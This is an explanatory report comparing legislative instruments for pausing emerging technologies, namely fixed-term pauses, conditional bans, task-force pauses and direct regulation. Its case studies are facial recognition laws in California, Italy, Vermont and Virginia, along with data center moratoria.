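# Moratoria on emerging technologies: fixed-term pauses, conditional bans, task-force pauses and direct regulation

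## What a moratorium is and how the four instruments differ

A moratorium is a temporary legal stop on an activity, which the government imposing it expects to end or reconsider later. Legislatures and city councils often impose one when a new technology arrives before there are rules for it. In the United States, local governments have paused solar farms, wind farms, battery storage, cryptocurrency mining and data centers. Most of these pauses last six to twelve months, according to *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a public dataset of 222 such measures. Officials mean to use the time to study the effects and write permanent rules.

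A legislature can ban an activity until a set date (a fixed-term pause), until it passes a law allowing the activity (a conditional ban), or until a task force delivers its study (a task-force pause). It can also let the activity continue and impose rules immediately (direct regulation). The four instruments differ mainly in what ends the restriction and in what the law will be if the legislature does nothing more (the default outcome). The default outcome matters because a legislature may not use the time a moratorium gives it.

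### Bans, sunset clauses and voluntary pauses

A permanent ban has no planned end. In *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (SRM360, 2025), an article on solar geoengineering (proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight), Josh Horton distinguishes bans from moratoria by their purpose. Governments ban an activity because they find it morally impermissible or too dangerous, and pause it to learn about the risks or to calm a dispute long enough to strike a bargain. A moratorium therefore needs a condition for lifting it, which Horton notes can be as easy as a short period passing or very demanding. If the condition is too vague or onerous for anyone to meet, the moratorium becomes a ban in practice. Horton gives the example of germ line gene therapy, which changes human DNA in ways that children inherit.

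The text of a law is a safer guide to which instrument it is than its stated aim alone, because legislators have mixed motives. Horton allows that a moratorium may result from a partly successful campaign for a ban. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*, an article from a trade association of American engineering firms, lists as one drawback that politicians can use a moratorium to avoid making a decision. The first thing to look for in the text is how the restriction ends.

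A sunset clause ends a law on a stated date without further action. It is a drafting device that can appear in a tax law or a licensing scheme as well as in a ban. A fixed-term pause is a ban with a sunset clause, which a conditional ban lacks.

Voluntary pauses are also called moratoria, but no law enforces them. In 1974 researchers agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. A year later they met at Asilomar, California, judged the risks manageable, and lifted the moratorium under strict guidelines. Similarly, a company that pauses sales of a product can resume them whenever it likes, and its competitors may not have paused at all.

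### The 2020 taxonomy

Facial recognition software identifies or verifies a person by comparing images of faces. *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States* (Jameson Spivack and Clare Garvie, 2020) sorts bills and laws on the technology into bans, moratoria and regulatory bills, and divides the moratoria into "time-bound" and "directive".

In this scheme, a ban stops all use. By July 2020, ten municipalities had passed bans, all in California and Massachusetts, but no state had. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019 and amended it that December because the original wording stopped city employees from using the face lock on their work phones. Any legislature can amend a ban it has passed, so a "permanent" ban is only one whose text doesn't provide for it to end.

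A time-bound moratorium, or fixed-term pause, stops nearly all use of a technology for a set period. Springfield, Massachusetts, adopted one in early 2020 that ran until 2025. A Maryland bill from 2020 would have stopped public and private use for one year, after which the act would lapse "with no further action required by the General Assembly". Spivack and Garvie warned that use would then resume with no safeguards if the legislature had not acted. California's law against facial recognition on police body cameras also had an end date and lapsed in 2023, but Spivack and Garvie classed it as a regulatory bill because it covered only one use.

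A directive moratorium stops an activity and orders a further step. Spivack and Garvie use the term for two rather different measures. The first is a pause for study. A 2019 Washington State bill would have paused government use while a task force, drawn from communities with a history of heavy surveillance, reported on the technology's possible effects. The state attorney general would also have had to certify, based on independent tests, that the tools in use had no accuracy or bias problems. The second is a ban that lasts until the legislature permits the activity. A 2019 Massachusetts bill would have prohibited government use of biometric surveillance "[a]bsent express statutory authorization", meaning a law that names the technology and permits it. Because the permission must be express, a police department can't claim that a general law on investigations already allows the software.

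The two are worth separating because a study can finish without a vote in the legislature, while a statute needs a majority and usually an executive's signature. They also differ in who decides later policy. Under the Washington bill, as Spivack and Garvie describe it, the task force would largely work out future policy. The Massachusetts bill set minimum terms in advance by requiring any authorizing law to say who could use the systems and for what purposes, set standards for data and audits, and protect civil rights. A task force may fail because it lacks money, authority or members from the communities most affected, whereas a bill to authorize the technology may never pass.

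This report therefore treats the directive type as two instruments, the conditional ban and the task-force pause. Vermont's ban on police use, which lasts until the legislature permits such use, is a conditional ban. New York's law on biometric technology in schools, which combined a ban with a study, is a task-force pause. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that members of Congress brought back a conditional ban in September 2026, in a bill that would require explicit congressional authorization for federal biometric systems.

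A new law can lift either a conditional ban or a permanent one, and if the legislature never acts again, the two have the same effect. A conditional ban differs in that it publicly states that the legislature expects to return to the question and lists what a law permitting the technology should contain. That list carries political weight but has limited legal force, because a later legislature can ordinarily drop the requirements in the same vote that permits the technology.

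### Direct regulation and the comparison

Direct regulation lets the activity continue, so it is not a moratorium, but it belongs in the comparison because legislators choose it as an alternative. The regulatory bills that Spivack and Garvie describe range from narrow ones, such as an Indiana proposal to require only a written policy on use and impact, to broad ones, such as Washington's 2020 law, which combined testing, human review and warrants for some uses. Many of these bills also set up a task force, so a bill that orders a study is a pause only if use stops while the study is under way.

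Policy debates move between pauses and direct regulation in both directions. Hill County became the first county in Texas to pause data centers, and a developer sued it for $100 million. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the commissioners rescinded the pause two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a development checklist. In Virginia and Georgia, proposals for transparency and for protecting electricity customers failed repeatedly, and campaigners then began to call for a statewide moratorium, according to advocates in Data Center Working Group's *The Data Center Debate Coming to Your Statehouse*.

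| Instrument | What ends the restriction | Who must act | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | The date in the law | Nobody, unless the legislature wants to renew or replace the ban | The activity resumes, with no new rules |
| Conditional ban | A new law that allows the activity | The legislature | The ban continues |
| Task-force pause | The arrival of a report, plus any further step the law requires | The body doing the study, and sometimes the legislature after it | Usually the ban continues until the report arrives; after that, it depends on the text |
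| Direct regulation | Amendment or repeal of the rules | Users and suppliers, who must comply; the legislature only to change the rules | The activity continues under the rules |

State law limits which instruments in the table towns and counties can use. Daniel Metzger explains in Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* that state law nearly always requires a local moratorium on development to have a clear, limited duration, often no more than a year, and to rest on a finding that officials need the time to study the issue or update their rules. An open-ended conditional ban on building is therefore mostly an option for states and Congress.

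### One ordinance, four drafts

Suppose the police in Port Ansel, an invented city, have started running suspects' photographs through facial recognition software, and the city council wants to respond. Three of its four possible drafts open with the same sentence, "No city department may use facial recognition."

The fixed-term draft adds: "This ordinance expires on January 1, 2029." The conditional draft adds: "This prohibition applies until the council passes an ordinance that expressly authorizes the use and states its permitted purposes." The task-force draft creates a panel of residents, technical experts and police, and adds: "This prohibition ends ninety days after the task force delivers its report to the council." The direct regulation draft replaces the opening sentence with: "A city department may use facial recognition only with a warrant, and shall publish the number of its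 searches each year."

Suppose the council splits evenly and passes nothing further on the subject. On January 2, 2029, the fixed-term draft has expired, and the police may again search without a warrant and without publishing anything. Under the conditional draft, they still may not use the software. Under the task-force draft, the result depends on whether the panel reported. If it never received a budget and never reported, the police still may not use the software. If it reported in 2027, the ninety days have run out, and the police may use the software even if the panel advised against doing so. Under direct regulation, the police have been searching with warrants all along.

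The wording of the draft therefore determines which side wins a tied vote. Members who want the police to have the software need only block a renewal of the fixed-term pause, while members who oppose it need only block an authorization under the conditional ban. Councils do tie on moratoria. In Memphis, Tennessee, a proposed 18-month moratorium on data centers failed 6–6, and a 135-day pause then passed 7–5 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

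Adding a few words to a draft can turn one instrument into another. If Port Ansel's task-force pause ended "when the council has legislated on the report", it would in effect be a conditional ban preceded by a study. The real Washington bill of 2019 seems to have worked this way. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, described it as a pause that would last until the two reports were complete and legislation based on them had passed.

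Recent data center measures in New York also combine elements of different instruments. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order No. 62 of July 2026 stops certain environmental permits for data centers that would draw more than 50 megawatts. The order runs for one year, which makes it a fixed-term pause, and a state agency studies the data centers' effects in the meantime. A separate New York bill, S9144, would impose a pause of at least three years and require two state agencies to issue reports and regulations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and Land Use*. A minimum term sets the earliest date the pause can end, but not the latest. The federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 is structured as a conditional ban, because it would halt construction of new data centers until legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI.

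### Other classifications

The Policing Project's survey of facial recognition bills, from about 2019, has separate headings for complete bans, partial bans, moratoria, prior democratic approval, and studies. It defines a moratorium as a temporary ban for a set period, but it lists the Massachusetts bills as moratoria even though they set no period. It lists a Vermont bill that requires specific authorization from the state's General Assembly under prior approval, although that bill has much the same effect as the Massachusetts bills. Sorting by what ends the restriction would put the Vermont and Massachusetts bills together.

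AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, part of a toolkit for campaigners and officials, separates outright bans on data centers from time-bound pauses. The Data Center Working Group distinguishes time-bound moratoriums, criteria-bound moratoriums and "guardrails", which correspond roughly to fixed-term pauses, pauses that last until a stated condition is met, and direct regulation. The term "criteria-bound" is useful but broad, since the criterion could be a statute, a report or a measurable target such as spare capacity on the electricity grid. Bommarito codes the texts of local moratoria against a list of 44 kinds of clause, a level of detail that suits a researcher comparing ordinances better than a legislator choosing an instrument.

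Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* (Melissa Birchard, August 2026) instead sorts state and local data center moratoriums into three types by their goals and characteristics. Birchard calls moratoriums a "blunt policy instrument" and argues that telling them apart can help officials understand their options. It may also help officials and companies find problems they could address before any pause, for example through more transparency or closer consultation with residents. However, moratoriums with the same goal can end in different ways. Two states might both pause data centers to protect their water supply, one for a year and the other until its legislature passes a water law, leaving developers with very different waits. Sorting by goal is more useful to someone hoping to make a pause unnecessary, but anyone who needs to know how long a pause could last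 will learn more from sorting by how it ends.

### Why facial recognition and data centers

Many of the examples concern facial recognition because American legislators proposed all four instruments for it within about two years, mostly for the same use by public bodies, and enough time has passed to see what happened to them. The technology was also widespread before most of the rules existed. Spivack and Garvie report that by 2016 a quarter of the country's nearly 18,000 police agencies had access to a system, and searches of driver's license photographs could reach more than half of American adults.

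The largest and most recent set of pauses covers data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Residents' worries about electricity bills and water have largely driven these pauses. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a research lab affiliated with the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November 2026. One year was the most common length among the 126 in the lab's database, and local governments had already extended at least 25.

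## Fixed-term pauses that end on a set date

A fixed-term pause can consist of little more than a prohibition and an end date. Maryland's Senate Bill 857 of 2020 would have banned facial recognition for one year. Spivack and Garvie found no other provisions or directions in the bill, so nobody would have had to study the technology or draft rules during the ban. At a hearing, legislators discussed an amendment to drop the ban on private use. The bill did not become law, and Maryland adopted rules for police use in 2024 without first imposing a pause.

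In theory, the deadline in such a simple law makes people pay attention. Spivack and Garvie argue that these bills start a discussion in legislative committees, whose members often know little about facial recognition, and that the discussion could lead to a permanent ban or strong rules.

### Choosing the length and the dates

The length of a pause determines how many chances legislators have to act before it ends. Maryland's General Assembly meets for about ninety days at the start of each year. If it had passed SB 857 in the spring of 2020, the ban would have expired the following spring, leaving only one regular session to act. Most Maryland laws take effect in June or later, so even if legislators had passed replacement rules in that session, the ban could have ended weeks or months before the rules took effect.

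Texas Senate Bill 261 bans the sale of cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells instead of slaughtering animals, for two years from September 1, 2025. The Texas legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years and finishes around the end of May, so members will have a full session in 2027 to renew or replace the ban before it lapses.

A longer pause gives a slow legislature more time to act, but it may also keep a restriction in force after the facts behind it have changed. In 2023, a California bill proposed restoring a lapsed ban on facial recognition with police body cameras for about ten years. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1034* (2023), explains that committee amendments cut the term to three years because technology often improves quickly. The legislature could then reconsider the ban in two years, before it expired.

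A pause burdens users less if it begins before a technology is in wide use, because they don't have to switch off systems they have already paid for. Officials may have work to do during the pause, as under New York's one-year order on data centers, or none, as in Maryland's bill. When the end date comes, the legislature can let the pause lapse, renew it, or replace it with rules or a permanent ban.

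### California: a lapse without a replacement

For three years from January 1, 2020, California's Assembly Bill 1215 barred police agencies and officers from installing, activating or using biometric surveillance systems, including facial recognition, with officers' body cameras or their footage. Assemblymember Phil Ting drafted the bill as a permanent ban, but amendments cut it to three years before it passed in 2019.

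The law did not restrict other police uses of the software, so an officer could run a still image from a shop's security camera through it. The committee's staff later called the law a moratorium, while Spivack and Garvie counted it as regulation. Both labels fit. The law was regulation because it let police use facial recognition under one restriction, and it was a fixed-term pause because that restriction completely banned one use until a set date. Treating it as a fixed-term pause is more useful for predicting what would happen on January 1, 2023.

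In 2022, the last year of the ban, Senator Steve Bradford introduced SB 1038 to make it permanent. Cities and states had promoted body cameras as a check on the police. The bill's sponsor, ACLU California Action, argued in *Keep Facial Recognition Off Police Body Cameras (SB 1038)* (2022) that facial recognition would turn the cameras into a means of watching the public. Officers' near-constant movement and the cameras' wide-angle lenses also blur and distort the images, which raises the risk of a false match.

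The bill failed amid opposition from law enforcement. According to Ting, even some lawmakers who had backed the three-year ban could not support a permanent one (Wu, 2023, *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition*). The end date had probably won votes in 2019 that a permanent ban would have lost, and the renewal bill lacked those votes. By then, some states and cities were retreating from similar bans as public attention turned to crime, and federal tests had found marked improvements in the software's accuracy.

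The ban lapsed on January 1, 2023. "With the ban expiring, we actually have no safeguards," Ting said that spring in Government Technology's *California Hears Bid to Re-Ban Police Facial Recognition Tech*. Legislators were then considering two bills.

Assemblymember Lori Wilson's AB 1034 would have restored the ban until 2034. Committee amendments changed the end date to January 1, 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a 2020 Purdue dissertation that found error rates as high as 100% when the person wearing the camera was moving. Committee staff thought better software would not fully solve the problem, because officers would still move and the cameras would still have a wide angle. More than 50 civil rights and social justice organizations supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement organizations opposed it.

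Ting had changed his approach. He told Government Technology that he did not believe a full ban or moratorium could pass the current legislature. His AB 642 would instead have set rules for police use of facial recognition from any source. According to Wu, the bill would have required a system to score 98% for accuracy in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body that evaluates such software. Police departments would have had to adopt written policies, record every search and report annually. They could not have used a match as the only reason for an arrest or a search.

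The bills were compatible, since one covered body cameras and the other covered all police use, and Ting thought both could pass. But their supporters disagreed about whether rules were worth having. Carmen-Nicole Cox of ACLU California Action argued that only a total ban would work, while police groups supported Ting's bill as a fair balance. Neither bill became law.

A third attempt, AB 1814, failed in the Senate Appropriations Committee in August 2024. It would have required police to have some reason for an arrest beyond a facial recognition match. In *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024) explain why the ACLU and more than 70 other groups opposed it. They argue that almost all known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition happened despite such a requirement already being in place, because police can easily find a second reason.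 For instance, an officer can put the software's match in a photo lineup, and a witness may pick out that person because he looks like the suspect. The bill would also have let police build search databases from driver's license photographs.

By August 2024, twenty months after the lapse, California had neither restored the ban nor replaced it with statewide rules. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle called the result a "legal grey area" and preferred it to a law in which the legislature approved police use. Police organizations could accept it too, since the state no longer prohibited the use they wanted. Each side had enough support to block the other's bill, and the ban could lapse without one. City bans such as San Francisco's did not depend on the state ban's end date. If AB 1034 had passed as amended, it would have expired on January 1, 2027, and its supporters would have needed to win the same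 argument again during 2026.

### Italy: two extensions and a decree for the police

Italy's pause has lasted longer than California's, partly because Parliament has renewed it twice. A law of December 2021 suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in public places and in places open to the public, such as shops. The suspension was to end on December 31, 2023, or earlier if Italy passed legislation on the subject.

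Italy's Parliament passed both the pause on facial recognition and its extensions. *Italy Institutes Partial Moratorium on Facial Recognition* (2022), a note from the American privacy organization EPIC, instead credits the pause to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. The Garante did intervene in November 2022 over the city of Lecce's plans for a facial recognition system.

In 2023 Parliament moved the end date to December 31, 2025. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026) extended the pause again, to December 31, 2027, but took effect on March 1, 2026, two months after the previous end date. Riccardo Magi, a member of Parliament for the small party +Europa, had proposed the extension as an amendment to the Milleproroghe, a decree that Italian governments issue each year to extend various legal deadlines.

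Without the extension, operators would still have had to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and Italy's ordinary data protection rules (Rete Diritti Umani Digitali, 2026). The GDPR requires a risk assessment before anyone processes biometric data, and sometimes the involvement of an authority. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali, a coalition of Italian civil society groups that campaigned for the extension, regarded relying on these rules alone as a real loss of protection compared with the pause. The rules would still have provided more protection than California had after its pause lapsed.

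The police have had an exception throughout. Under the extended pause, as the coalition describes it, the owner of a cinema or supermarket may not install facial recognition cameras. The police may use them to prevent and prosecute crime if the Garante gives a favorable opinion, and courts and prosecutors do not need one. The EU's AI Act has also banned real-time facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025, unless a member state passes a law setting up a system to authorize it. Italy had no such law until September 2026, so the exception covered only searches of recorded footage.

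Events at Rome's Olympic Stadium suggest that the police did not always stay within the exception. Rijtano (2026) reports in *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome’s Olympic Stadium* that the Interior Ministry ran a facial recognition system there from 2021 to 2025. When it was on, cameras took seven photographs of each person who entered, and the operators stored them for seven days with the name, date of birth and seat number from the ticket. If a crime occurred, an operator could upload a picture of the suspect and compare it with the whole crowd.

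The Garante had approved an earlier system in 2016, under an older law, but did not inspect the new one until August 2024. In March 2025 the interior minister told the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. On May 28 the Garante wrote to the ministry that the system lacked an adequate legal basis, and the ministry switched it off the next day. The pause had been in force for more than three years by then. Independent checks were difficult because officials, according to the coalition, repeatedly cited state secrecy to refuse its requests for information about police use.

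On August 4, 2026, the Italian government gave final approval to a decree that provides a legal basis for facial recognition systems. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that it became Legislative Decree 160 of September 9 and took effect on September 30. The decree allows the police to identify people in real time in certain cases if a judicial authority authorizes it.

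Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes preventive use under the text approved in August. The police may use facial recognition to look for missing persons and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, or to act against specific threats. A senior police commander applies to the public prosecutor, who must define the area and the people sought. Permission lasts up to fifteen days and can be extended once by the same length. If the police act without permission, they must stop and delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The Garante had warned in July that an exception this loosely worded would weaken the safeguards, and the approved text still did not list the cases the exception covers.

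The decree also permits a version of what happened at the stadium. At places and events with particular security needs, the police may link face images to the identities on people's tickets, keep the images for seven days and search them after a crime, according to Studio Cataldi's *IA*. The government's first draft would have converted every face in the crowd into biometric data on arrival. Rijtano reports that the government dropped this step after the Garante objected that it would breach the AI Act. The cameras may still photograph everyone, but the images may be converted into biometric data only after a crime.

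The decree's rules on facial recognition govern the police. Article 1 of the June draft, Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), limits these rules to the police forces, which it defines by reference to a 1981 law on the national forces. The draft does not permit shops or cinemas to use facial recognition, and a city government with a plan like Lecce's also seems to fall outside it. On this reading, the moratorium continues until the end of 2027 for private operators and most public bodies, while the police now work under separate rules.

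This reading could be challenged. The pause ends early if Italy adopts comprehensive legislation on the subject, and a company that wanted to install cameras could argue that the decree qualifies. That argument looks weak because the decree covers only police work, and accepting it would leave private operators without the specific rules that the pause was meant to allow time for. It is also unclear whether the police still need the Garante's favorable opinion when the decree now requires a prosecutor's permission.

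If this reading is right, Italy has replaced its pause with rules for one group of users and kept it for the rest. The group that got rules first already had an exception to the pause and a ministry to draft its rules. For shops and cinemas, the pause will end at the end of 2027 unless Parliament acts again.

### Other pauses, replaced or renewed

Virginia used its pause to develop regulations, as supporters had said it would. In 2013 the state stopped most government use of drones for two years. The American Civil Liberties Union said at the time, in a statement that Spivack and Garvie quote, that lawmakers wanted to work with the police and others on "reasonable regulations". In 2015 the General Assembly passed a law that requires the police to get a warrant for most uses of a drone, and it took effect on July 1, as the pause ended.

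Springfield's pause on facial recognition ran to 2025, but the safeguards came from the Massachusetts legislature, which regulated the technology in a police reform law of December 2020. Since 2021, police have generally needed a court order for a facial recognition search and have had to request the search through a state agency or the FBI. Those rules would still have bound Springfield's police if the city council had let its pause lapse.

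In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Parliament has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2030, when it will have lasted twenty-five years. In 2012, a national research program on the risks and benefits of the crops reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to the genetic modification. Parliament extended the moratorium again that December, so a lack of research does not explain the renewals. Many Swiss farmers and consumers see a market advantage in food without genetic modification, a commercial question that more safety research does not settle.

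In 2025, Indiana, like Texas, paused the sale of cultivated meat for two years. Indiana's House Bill 1425 bans sales until June 30, 2027, and then allows them if sellers label the meat as an imitation meat product. The Texas ban has no comparable rule for the period after it ends. Neither pause has ended yet.

### Does use resume without safeguards?

Spivack and Garvie warned in 2020 that if a pause ends before the legislature acts, people will start using the technology again and no safeguards will apply to them. The second prediction was right about statewide rules on body cameras in California. Three years was enough time for legislators to write several versions of the rules, but none passed before the ban ended or soon after.

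There is much less evidence on whether California's police began using the software with their cameras. At a hearing in March 2023, the vice chair of the Assembly's Public Safety Committee, a former police sergeant, asked how often facial recognition had helped the police catch violent criminals or find missing people. Cox answered that such testimony was "conspicuously absent". According to AB 1034's findings, Axon, the most prominent maker of body cameras, had rejected facial recognition for them because of possible inaccuracy and abuse. Axon could reverse that decision at any time, but the end of a ban does not by itself put a product on the market, so the lapse may at first have changed police practice less than it changed the law.

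Elsewhere the prediction has mostly not come true. Virginia had its warrant rule ready on time, Massachusetts had passed rules that covered Springfield, and Switzerland has never let growers begin. Italy missed its deadline by two months, but the GDPR applied in the meantime. This handful of well-known cases can't show how often pauses lapse in general, but it does suggest some conditions under which a lapse is likely to do harm.

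A fixed-term pause is riskier where it's the only restriction on a technology, because when it ends, the technology comes back under whatever general law exists. In Italy, that law already treats biometric data as sensitive and lets a regulator intervene, as the Garante did at the stadium. In California, Ting could find no regulations or best practices on facial recognition with body cameras.

Pauses also differ in how hard they are to renew. Magi could attach a new date to a bill that Parliament had to deal with anyway, and the government had strong reasons to pass that bill because many unrelated deadlines depended on it. Bradford and Wilson each needed a separate bill on a single controversial subject, which had to pass several committees and both houses before going to the governor. Local governments can usually renew a pause more easily, since a council can often extend an ordinance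 by a simple vote. That may help explain why so many of the one-year data center pauses have already been extended.

Easy renewal can make an end date a poor guide to when a restriction will be over. The Swiss moratorium was due to end in 2010 but has been extended repeatedly, and growers who expected a five-year delay may wait twenty-five years. A fixed end date can also disappoint people who want regulation, as it did the Californians who expected the legislature to use its three years to write rules and got none.

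Indiana's law deals with the objection most directly because it also sets the rule that applies after the pause. If legislators do nothing more before June 30, 2027, sales become legal with a label. A label is a light safeguard, and legislators had to choose it before learning anything from the pause. But a legislature that can agree on minimum rules at the start can do the same, and a tied vote later would leave those rules in force. AB 1215 could have required police, for example, to get a warrant to use facial recognition on body camera footage after January 1, 2023. Such a clause might have been no easier to agree on in 2019 than in 2023, when the ACLU and the police wanted opposite things.

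## Conditional bans that only a new law can lift

Most conditional bans use the same few clauses, and Virginia's 2021 law on police use of facial recognition, House Bill 2031, contains all of them in about a page. Unusually, rules replaced the ban in 2022, and the ban returned when those rules expired in 2026.

### The clauses, one at a time

Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 537* (2021), local and campus police departments may not "purchase or deploy" facial recognition. This wording arguably still allows a department to ask another agency to run a photograph for it. Massachusetts Senate Bill 1385 of 2019 would have closed that gap by forbidding officials to acquire, possess, access or use such a system, or to use information from a system that someone else operates.

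Virginia's ban applies "unless" a statute expressly authorizes the purchase or deployment, and Vermont's applies "until" the legislature authorizes use. The two words have the same effect because neither is tied to a date.

Under Virginia's definition of express authorization, a statute must mention facial recognition. A budget for "modern investigative equipment", for example, would not be enough.

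Some bans also set minimum requirements for the authorizing law. Virginia's ban required that law to keep each system under the exclusive control of the department using it, make the data confidential, forbid the department to share or resell the data, and allow access only with a warrant.

Under the last clause, departments that already had the software had to stop using it on July 1, 2021, and could start again only if the General Assembly passed an authorizing act. Without a clause like this, a ban on purchasing might have let those departments keep using it.

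### Why the minimum contents do not bind

A legislature generally cannot limit what a later legislature may enact. The US Supreme Court stated in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that a legislature may repeal any act that an earlier one had the power to pass. If Virginia's legislators pass a statute that authorizes facial recognition by name but omits the warrant requirement listed in the earlier statute, the later statute prevails, and a court would not strike it down for the omission.

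Even if a ban says that only a later statute naming the technology can lift it, a court may find that a statute lifts the ban without naming the technology. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court considered an 1871 federal law under which a new statute does not reduce the penalty for past crimes unless it expressly says so. In 2010, Congress had shortened the mandatory sentences for crack cocaine without expressly applying the change to past crimes. The Court still applied the shorter sentences to people who had committed their crimes before the change but were sentenced after it, because the rest of the law made Congress's intention clear enough. The earlier Congress could tell courts how to read an ambiguous statute, but it could not make later Congresses use particular words.

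A ban that only a new law can lift binds everyone below the legislature. A police chief cannot waive it, and a state legislature can impose it on its cities. A few kinds of law also bind the legislature. A state legislature cannot override the state constitution by ordinary statute, and in California it usually needs voters' approval to change a law passed by initiative.

A list of minimum contents for the new law puts political pressure on the legislature. Members who voted for a warrant requirement one year have to explain why they dropped it the next, and campaigners can compare the new bill with the old list. The strength of that pressure depends on how many members care about being consistent.

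### Vermont: one narrow exception

Vermont's Act 166 of 2020 bars police from using facial recognition, or information obtained with it, until the General Assembly authorizes the use. It does not specify what the later law must contain. From the start, the act made one exception for uses that the state's law on police drones would allow, generally those involving footage of the surveillance target. When Governor Phil Scott signed the act, the ACLU of Vermont called its limits on police use the strongest in the country and noted that other states' laws covered only body cameras.

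Within a year, the legislature passed Act 17 of 2021, which allows police to use facial recognition when they investigate the sexual exploitation of children. An officer must already have an image of a victim, possible victim or suspect, and may search for that person only in electronic media that police have lawfully seized in the same investigation. An investigator can therefore search the 100,000 pictures on a seized laptop for one child, but can't run the child's face through the state's driver's license photographs.

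Vermont does not seem to have authorized anything else since. MultiState's *Vermont AI Policy Overview* lists the 2021 exception and no later one. This is weak evidence of the current law, because the overview is undated and the newest law it mentions is from 2024.

Act 17 is close to what supporters of conditional bans hope for. Investigators needed a particular use, and the legislature permitted only that use. The request was easy to grant, though, because few legislators would vote against finding abused children, and a search confined to a seized laptop does not affect the general public.

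### Virginia: from ban to rules and back

HB 2031 passed Virginia's Senate 39–0 and its House 99–0, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group that supported the bill. The ban took effect on July 1, 2021, and did not cover the State Police. Eight months later, lawmakers approved a bill to lift it, Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

That bill was SB 741, which became law on April 27, 2022. Its text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), lists fourteen purposes for which police may use the software. They include identifying someone reasonably suspected of a crime, finding missing people and witnesses, identifying the dead, and checking whether someone has obtained a driver's license under a false identity. Several purposes are broad. For example, police may run a search to identify a suspect in any crime, however minor, on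 reasonable suspicion, which is a lower standard than the probable cause required for a warrant.

The software must have reached "at least 98 percent true positives" in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on at least one set of images relevant to how police will use it. At 98 percent, the software finds the right person 98 times out of 100 when that person is in the database. The true positive rate does not measure how often the software picks out an innocent person when the right one is not in the database, which is the error that leads to wrongful arrests. The law also requires "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, without giving a number.

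Other provisions limit how police can use facial recognition. They may not cite a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, but a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence. They may not track an identified person through public places in real time or build a database of faces from live video. An operator who searches for an unauthorized purpose commits a misdemeanor, and the department must dismiss anyone who does it twice. Departments must publish their policies and report their searches each year.

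SB 741 removed the list of minimum contents that HB 2031 had prescribed. It deleted the sentences on exclusive control and on access by warrant, and replaced them with narrower limits on uploading images to a company's database. Both chambers had adopted the list without a single opposing vote, and they dropped it a year later with 54 votes in the House and 27 in the Senate. No court had to rule on whether the list was binding, because the new act amended the old one.

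#### Two readings of 2022

On one reading, the conditional ban worked. Anyone who wanted police to have the software had to ask the legislature, which responded with a detailed statute. Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), written for a trade group whose members sell such systems, calls SB 741 the most stringent law in the country regulating the technology. The association adds that the ban had passed quickly, with little review, at the height of the pandemic. According to Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned*, many legislators regarded the 2021 law as only a temporary measure. SB 741 also regulated the State Police's use of the technology for the first time.

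On the other reading, supporters of the technology undid a ban before it had achieved anything. The ACLU of Virginia asked why legislators were in such a rush to expand a practice it considered unreliable and harmful. Nearly 900 people wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin asking for a veto, and he returned the bill with changes that the ACLU called inconsequential. The ban had come with no study, so legislators in March 2022 knew little more about how the software performed in Virginia than they had a year earlier.

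The first reading is right about procedure, because the legislature acted openly, by name and in detail, and the "unless" clause could require nothing more. The second is right about substance, because the first authorization did not keep the terms that were supposed to make an authorization safe. The timing is less dramatic than either side suggests. SB 741 took effect on July 1, 2022, but no local department could use the software until the State Police had published a model policy, which was due by January 1, 2023. Local police therefore went about eighteen months without lawful access.

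#### The return of the ban in 2026

Hardly any department used its new permission. SB 741 ordered a state agency to analyze the departments' published data, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025) found that no police department had reported using facial recognition in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed 199 local and campus departments and received 154 usable answers. Of those, 151 departments had not used the software, most often because they lacked the money or had never considered it. Fewer cited the difficulty of complying with the state's policy and reporting rules. The other three had used it without reporting it to the agency; two cited ongoing investigations, and one did not know it had to report. The Virginia State Police recorded no searches in 2025, according to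 its *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026).

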